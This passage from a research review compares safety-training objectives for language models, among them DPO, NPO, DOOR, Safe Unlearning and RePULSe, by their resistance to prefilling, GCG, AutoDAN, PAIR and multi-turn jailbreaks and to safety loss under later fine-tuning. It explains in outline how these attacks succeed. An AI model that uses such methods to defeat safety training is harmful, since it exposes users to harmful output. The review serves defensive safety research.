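In all three models, the internal direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones was more similar between supervised training and ORPO than between either of them and training with reasoning. Adding a preference term therefore seems to change how refusals work inside a model less than adding reasoning does.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that no method combined refusal that does not depend on a few components, safety adjustments that leave general ability intact, and errors that small local edits can correct. In the ORPO version of Llama, for instance, pushing the internal state towards refusal cut accuracy on 200 MMLU questions from 28.5% to 11.5%. They call the pattern a trilemma, which is a strong term given that the evidence comes from nine trained models of similar size. Some measurements were also unstable. Two runs of the same Gemma model under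 matched conditions gave different refusal decisions on 18 of 256 harmless prompts.

### Harmful responses that nobody collected

Even a method that completely suppresses its negative examples may miss harmful responses that aren't in its dataset. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) reports that unlearning from an explicit list of harmful examples generalised poorly to jailbreaks. DPO with refusals did better, typically leaving an attack success rate of 5–10%. The paper's own method makes the model forget everything outside a chosen domain, which reduced the rate to nearly zero but also destroyed harmless abilities. It could therefore suit a specialised assistant but not a general chatbot.

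Reinforcement learning samples responses from the model as it trains instead of using a fixed dataset, so it rarely penalises a harmful response once that response has become unlikely. For a softmax, the average update to a response's logit is proportional to the response's probability. A harmful response with a probability of one in a million would appear about once in a million training samples, but about 1,000 times in a billion conversations with users.

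*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes RePULSe, a method that concentrates during training on finding responses that the language model might still give and that a reward model scores badly.

target(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · exp(−c · r(x, y))

Here r is the reward and c sets how strongly the target favours bad responses. Suppose a model gives a safe reply with reward 5 in 999 of 1,000 cases and a harmful reply with reward −5 in the other one. With c = 1, the harmful reply makes up 96% of the target.

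Sampling exactly from this distribution is impractical, so a second language model, the *proposal*, learns to imitate it. RePULSe draws several responses from the proposal and corrects for the proposal's errors by weighting each response by its value under the target distribution divided by its probability under the proposal. The main model's loss combines ordinary reinforcement learning with gradient ascent on these responses.

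L = L_RL + α · E_target[ log π(y | x) ]

α sets the strength of the gradient ascent. The target changes as the main model learns, because it contains π. On the toy prompt, once harmful A has become rare and harmful B has gained the probability that A lost, the proposal should shift to harmful B, which gradient ascent on a fixed example of harmful A cannot do.

The first test used DistilGPT2, a single prompt ("This man is a") and replies of at most two tokens, so the total probability of a bad word could be calculated exactly. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly and then stalled. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

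Larger tests used chat models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, on 20,000 adversarial and ordinary prompts. Every method used the same total number of samples, but RePULSe draws two sets per step, so it made half as many updates. It still achieved a better trade-off between average reward and the frequency of very low-reward outputs, though with the smaller model only where such outputs were already rare. It also seemed to resist an automated jailbreak better, but that test had only ten prompts.

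RePULSe's advantage depended on training the main model almost to convergence, which strong KL penalties made possible on a small budget. With weaker penalties, it did much worse than standard methods that used the same number of samples. The researchers also warn that a model that rarely misbehaves may give the proposal too little to learn from, which could be a problem for large chat models with prior safety training. The proposal learns to produce harmful outputs, so a capable one would be dangerous if it leaked.

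The same reward model guided the training and identified the bad outputs in these larger tests, so any harm it does not detect would be missed in both training and testing.

### After further fine-tuning

People often fine-tune a finished model for harmless reasons, such as teaching it a company's writing style, and this often weakens its safety training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports a supplementary experiment in which a Llama 3.1 model trained with DPO had an attack success rate of 0%. After brief fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the rate was 67%. Fifty times as much harmless data raised it only to 68%, so nearly all of the increase happened early in fine-tuning.

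*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) also found that DPO at first made models safer than supervised fine-tuning did, but that their safety declined noticeably with further training. The decline was smaller when the preferred responses were natural and helpful than when they came from the dataset's own safety pairs. This held for all three models tested, Alpaca, Vicuna and Mistral, which are fairly old. One possible reason is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, a finding Yang and colleagues cite from earlier work.

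Like direct preference optimisation, inverted-gradient training can make a harmful output unlikely without removing it. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, tested gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation (NPO) and a third method. With all three methods, later training partly restored the unlearned answers, even when the new text had little to do with them. Training on closely related text restored more.

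*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes a 6-billion-parameter model trained with gradient ascent to unlearn material. The model withstood jailbreaks, other prompting and light modification, but further training restored its performance, so the material had not been removed.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) investigates why unrelated training can undo erasure, using networks that learn to recognise logical clauses. During recovery, the weights consistently moved along the line of the original erasure. Random drift alone does not explain this well, although erasure often leaves the weights so close to where they started that a random nudge might be enough to undo it.

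These experiments use different models, data and measures of recovery, so they do not show whether DPO or inverted-gradient training lasts longer. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) recommends comparing an unlearned model's internal representations, as well as its outputs, with those of a retrained model. Developers rarely have such a retrained model for harmful responses. They can repeat their safety tests after every round of fine-tuning, but once they publish the weights, other people can train the model further without running those tests.

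## Comparisons of the objectives on the same safety data

Few researchers have trained models with both DPO and an inverted loss on the same harmful questions, so results from separate studies are a poor basis for ranking the two methods. Two studies make this comparison on chat models. Both propose nearly the same combination, supervised training on refusals plus NPO on harmful responses, and find it safer than refusal training alone. Their DPO results differ, and much of the difference seems to come from the value of β and how the researchers prepared the refusals.

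### Refusing after a harmful opening

A model that has learned to refuse only at the start of a reply may not refuse once a reply is under way. A *prefilling attack* exploits this by supplying the first words of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. Anyone who runs an open model can do this, because they control the text the model continues.

Zhao and colleagues designed DOOR (dual-objective optimisation for refusal) with this attack in mind. Its loss has two parts.

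L_DOOR = −E[ log π(y_s | x, first k tokens of y_h) ] + L_NPO

The first part is supervised training on the refusal y_s, given the prompt x and the first k tokens of the harmful response y_h, where k is chosen at random. This is ordinary refusal training when k is zero, but larger values teach the model to stop partway through a harmful response and refuse. The second part applies NPO to y_h, and a retain loss protects the model's ordinary abilities.

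A variant, W-DOOR, gives each token of the refusal its own weight.

w_t = exp(r_t / τ)

The reward r_t is the token's log-probability under a safety-trained model minus its log-probability under the reference model. Tokens that turn a harmful reply into a refusal, such as "cannot", tend to have high rewards. The study uses τ = 5, so a reward of 5 nats gives a weight of 2.7 and a reward of zero gives a weight of 1.

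The researchers compared both losses with supervised refusal training and DPO on two 2024 models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B. All four methods in the table used harmful openings in training. Besides prefilling, the attacks were GCG, which appends an optimised string of tokens to the request, AutoDAN, which searches for readable jailbreaks, and conversations of 2 to 10 turns. Each cell gives the percentage for Llama, then for Gemma. The last column shows accuracy, and the others show attack success rates.

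| Training | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7, 34.6 | 30.7, 19.0 | 19.8, 9.8 | 52.1, 55.4 | 57.7, 53.6 |
| Supervised refusals | 7.1, 1.0 | 14.3, 15.6 | 13.6, 2.0 | 51.1, 50.5 | 56.4, 51.3 |
| DPO | 21.0, 6.0 | 13.3, 14.8 | 13.8, 4.8 | 52.1, 44.6 | 56.4, 47.8 |
| DOOR | 5.5, 0.9 | 9.3, 10.6 | 9.5, 1.5 | 48.9, 52.5 | 56.5, 50.4 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4, 0.5 | 9.3, 10.3 | 8.8, 2.0 | 44.7, 34.7 | 57.3, 50.7 |

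DPO is clearly the weakest of the four objectives against prefilling, but on Llama it does about as well as supervised training against GCG and AutoDAN. Its effect on general ability also varies by model. It lowered Gemma's HellaSwag accuracy by 5.8 points, more than twice as much as supervised training did, but both methods lowered Llama's by 1.3 points.

Multi-turn attacks still succeeded about half the time against most of the trained models. The reported rates for Llama would fit a test of about 94 conversations, in which attacks succeeded three fewer times against the DOOR-trained model than against the original. On Gemma, DPO did better than DOOR, but only W-DOOR made a sizeable difference. W-DOOR was also the only method whose attack success rate fell as conversations grew longer. The researchers suggest that its weighting encourages refusal after a longer harmful passage.

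Zhao and colleagues included gradient ascent in their HellaSwag comparison, but their main table of attacks includes neither gradient ascent nor NPO alone. In a separate prefilling comparison, NPO came closer than supervised training to DPO's attack success rates.

They conclude that resistance to prefilling is a reliable guide to robustness in general, but one of their baselines counts against this. It is a published version of Llama-3-8B trained with *circuit breakers*, a method that disrupts the model's internal representations of harmful text. Prefilling succeeded against it 33.8% of the time, more often than against DPO. GCG succeeded 4.5% of the time, AutoDAN never and multi-turn attacks 21.3%, all less often than against W-DOOR. Its developers used different training data, so these results can't be used to rank the methods, but the model's resistance to prefilling did not predict its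 resistance to the other attacks.

### Harmful openings or the loss

Most of DOOR's gain against prefilling came from supervised training with harmful openings. On Llama, this training cut the attack success rate by 47.6 points, and adding NPO cut it by another 1.6. NPO mattered more for attacks that differ from the training examples. It contributed 5.0 of the 21.4 points DOOR gained against GCG and 4.1 of the 10.3 points it gained against AutoDAN.

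The supervised figures still combine the effects of the refusals and the harmful openings. The researchers separated these effects for DPO by also training it without the openings. That version was more vulnerable to prefilling, and increasingly so as the attacker supplied more of the answer. The training data therefore explains a large part of the results, and a developer could use harmful openings with almost any refusal loss.

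The loss still made a difference, since DPO training also included the openings but defended less well against prefilling than supervised training did. Zhao and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that DPO's gradient can fade while the refusal is still unlikely, whereas they describe a supervised refusal term as giving the refusal's logit a constant push.

That description leaves out the softmax term in their formula. The push towards the refusal is one minus its probability, as in any supervised training, so it is not constant. The contrast with DPO still holds. If the refusal's probability is still 0.05 but the harmful response's log-probability has fallen by 40 nats, DPO's weight on the pair at β = 0.1 is only 0.018, whereas the supervised push is still 0.95.

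Their second reason is likelihood displacement, which they measured directly. After a harmful opening from the training data, the DPO model gave the words of the refusal less probability than the original model did. Razin and colleagues had instead seen refusals gain probability when they trained on pairs of a refusal and a harmful answer. The results may be compatible, because a refusal can become more likely at the start of a reply and less likely in the middle of one.

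Zhao and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each trained model's next-token probabilities and the original model's at each token position. DPO and NPO mainly changed predictions for the first few tokens. Supervised training with harmful openings also changed predictions at later positions, and W-DOOR changed predictions the most. An attacker who supplies the opening of a response skips the positions where DPO changed predictions most.

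The paper also concludes that stronger robustness requires a model to move further from its original distribution. The evidence is a correlation across a handful of training methods, measured on the training data. A collapsed model has also moved far from its original distribution, so the size of the move can't be what makes a model safe.

### What the XSTest figure counts

The study also measures over-refusal by the refusal rate on XSTest, and treats lower rates as better. Llama's rate was 40.9% before training, 45.6% after DPO, 39.6% after supervised training, 40.7% after DOOR and 44.0% after W-DOOR. The rate before training is surprisingly high for an ordinary chat model asked only harmless questions.

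The refusal rates were almost certainly calculated over XSTest's unsafe prompts as well as its safe ones. The study's appendix describes the test as 350 safe queries, but XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Every rate in the table corresponds to a whole number of refusals out of 450, and several do not correspond to any whole number out of 250 or 350. Out of 450 prompts, the original Llama model would have refused 184, the DPO model 205 and the DOOR model 183.

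If so, the figure can't measure over-refusal. A perfect model would refuse all 200 unsafe prompts and nothing else, and its refusal rate of 44.4% would score as worse than the untrained model's. DPO's 21 additional refusals could be mistakes or improvements. The total shows only that the DPO model refused at least five safe prompts.

This also weakens the paper's more encouraging suggestion that longer training helps the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The evidence is that, over ten passes through the data, the XSTest rate often fell while resistance to prefilling improved. But the rate would also fall if the model began answering some of the unsafe prompts.

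### Safe Unlearning

The second comparison counts safe prompts only. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), not the team that proposed NPO, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 on 100 harmful questions from HarmBench. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a refusal, and a version of Llama 3 without safety restrictions wrote a harmful answer. The researchers checked both by hand and added 1,000 ordinary conversations. Their combined loss, Safe Unlearning, has three terms.

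L = α · L_NPO + γ · L_refusal + L_retain

L_refusal and L_retain are supervised training on the refusals and the ordinary conversations, respectively. Unlike DOOR, the combined objective uses no harmful openings. Without L_refusal, both models answered harmful questions with strings such as "useruseruser". Without L_retain, Llama's score on MT-Bench, which grades free-text answers out of 10, fell from 6.78 to 3.23, but its MMLU score dropped by only about a point.

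The table shows DPO at two values of β because its results depended so much on that setting. Each cell gives the percentage for Llama, then for Mistral. The first four columns are attack success rates on 100 harmful questions not used in training. PAIR is an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request based on the model's responses.

| Training | Hand-written jailbreaks | GCG | PAIR | Prefilling | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
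|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 67.8, 74.2 | 73, 87 | 80, 73 | 87, 92 | 4.0, 2.8 |
| Supervised refusals | 54.3, 27.3 | 68, 84 | 69, 65 | 88, 85 | 4.4, 5.6 |
| DPO, larger β | 24.1, 7.7 | 34, 28 | 48, 41 | 12, 0 | 8.8, 17.6 |
| DPO, smaller β | 0.2, 0.4 | 2, 1 | 14, 25 | 0, 0 | 35.6, 24.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 3.9, 7.4 | 3, 1 | 7, 19 | 0, 0 | 5.2, 10.0 |
| Safe Unlearning | 0.8, 1.7 | 4, 5 | 15, 26 | 0, 0 | 29.6, 7.2 |

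With the smaller β, DPO stops attacks about as well as Safe Unlearning. It also suppresses harmful answers much more thoroughly than DPO with the larger β. Llama's perplexity on harmful answers to the test questions was 1.7 after training on ordinary data only, 2.2 after DPO with the larger β, about 855,000 after DPO with the smaller β, and about 589,000 after Safe Unlearning. Zhang and colleagues therefore count DPO as an unlearning method when β is small enough.

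The smaller β also caused over-refusal. On Mistral, DPO with this setting refused more than three times as many safe prompts as Safe Unlearning. On Llama the difference was only 15 prompts out of 250, but both methods refused so many that few developers would accept either without further training on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Circuit breakers had low refusal rates partly because the method often produced nonsense, which was not counted as refusal.

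Supervised training did far worse here than in Zhao and colleagues' study. It did not improve Llama's resistance to prefilling, whereas Zhao and colleagues had cut the attack success rate on Llama to 7.1%. The obvious explanation is that this training set contained no harmful openings, although the models, data and attacks also differ. DPO and Safe Unlearning resisted prefilling without being trained on such openings, apparently because they made the rest of the harmful answer unlikely too. The prefilled text may also have been easier to resist here, because it was only a short phrase introducing the answer, while Zhao and colleagues supplied up to 25 tokens.

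Of the comparisons in the two studies, the one between supervised training and Safe Unlearning best isolates the effect of an inverted term, because the two losses differ mainly in the NPO term. On unseen questions, adding that term cut GCG's success rate on Llama from 68% to 4%.

### Why 100 harmful answers were enough

Zhang and colleagues find that training a model against 100 harmful answers also suppresses its answers to other harmful questions, which they call a ripple effect. Jailbreaks vary widely in wording but produce similar answers. Supervised training teaches the model to recognise a harmful question, so it can fail when the question is disguised, whereas training against the harmful answer works whatever the question looks like.

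This effect appears in the probabilities of individual words. In a harmful answer about hiring a hitman, which was not in the training data, the probability of the word "criminal" fell from 0.51 to 0.00004. The probability of opening a harmful answer with "Here" fell from 0.23 to less than one in ten billion, but in an ordinary answer about business etiquette it fell only from 0.934 to 0.928. The model's internal representations of harmful answers also cluster together, apart from those of harmless answers.

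The researchers describe the result as removal of harmful knowledge, but these measurements would also fit models that had learned to suppress such words in harmful contexts. Another of their checks fits this explanation too. They asked 100 harmless questions that draw on related knowledge, such as how a city's water supply works, and Llama still gave detailed and useful answers to 97% of them and Mistral to 99%. The models therefore stayed useful on related topics, but this also means that much of the knowledge remained.

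The ripple effect was weaker where harmful answers have little in common. Two sets of instructions for a pipe bomb share most of their steps, while two articles denying a genocide can use different arguments. Many of PAIR's successful attacks were requests for open-ended content like these articles. In a test with GCG on 16 categories of risk, Safe Unlearning was also less effective on implicit bias and on requests whose harmfulness depends on context, such as how to build a chemical sprayer.

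### Results from 2025 and 2026

*SafeLLM* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that its unlearning method reduced attack success more than supervised training and DPO did on Vicuna, LLaMA and GPT-J, all fairly old models. The method also finds and neutralises the feed-forward parts of the network that contribute to harmful text, so its advantage can't be attributed to an inverted loss alone. The paper calls the forgetting irreversible, a strong claim given how often further training has restored unlearned material in other studies.

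*JPU* (2026) retests Safe Unlearning against a larger mix of attacks and compares it with three other unlearning defences, but not with DPO. Attack success rates for Safe Unlearning were mostly below 14%, so its robustness was not limited to the original tests. The paper's own method, which keeps collecting jailbreaks from the model and training against them, did better in nearly every scenario.

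*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a Brazilian Portuguese model with about 1 billion parameters, describes three failed attempts to use DPO. The model kept complying with harmful requests after each attempt, and its developers then turned to supervised safety training. One attempt used pairs from the harmful part of a public dataset. Another, with β = 0.1, paired a good refusal with the model's own harmful reply. The developers warn that DPO's training accuracy and margin can look perfect even when the model's behaviour has not changed.

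The developers explain that these measures compare two fixed sequences, while the first token the model chooses largely decides how it behaves. For example, if a refusal starts with a probability of one in a million, training can make it a thousand times more likely, a gain of 6.9 nats, and the model will still refuse only once in a thousand replies. The developers blame the model's strong initial tendency to comply and the small dataset. DPO may therefore need supervised refusal training first.

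### What the comparisons hold equal

Every method trains on the same questions, but supervised training does not use the harmful answers that DPO and the combined losses use. Some of the advantage of DOOR and Safe Unlearning over supervised training could therefore come from the additional examples. DPO is the fairer comparison, and their lead over it is smaller or absent, depending on β.

The source of the responses may also put DPO at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues took the refusals from GPT-4o and the harmful answers from another model, whereas the Bilibili team favoured pairs in which the model being trained wrote both responses. The criterion for ranking each pair matters too. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) also includes W-DOOR among its baselines, along with three versions of DPO that rank pairs by safety, by helpfulness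 or by an equal mix of the two.

Tuning is harder to equalise, because a learning rate that suits one loss may not suit another, and Zhang and colleagues list one rate for each model. Zhao and colleagues' main table has a single row for DPO. In the Safe Unlearning experiments, changing β alone cut GCG's success rate on Llama from 34% to 2%, a larger difference than any between DPO and DOOR. Small differences deserve little weight in any case, because each percentage point in most of Zhang and colleagues' attack results is one question.

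Both studies add a retain loss to standard DPO, so their DPO results are probably better than DPO alone would give. Neither reports training on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, which could reduce over-refusal in every method and might change how the methods rank.

The models in both studies date from 2024, and those trained with DPO have at most 8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues extended their test to Qwen2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters but left DPO out of these larger runs. On the largest model, GCG attacks succeeded 62% of the time after supervised training and 1% after Safe Unlearning, with no loss on MMLU.
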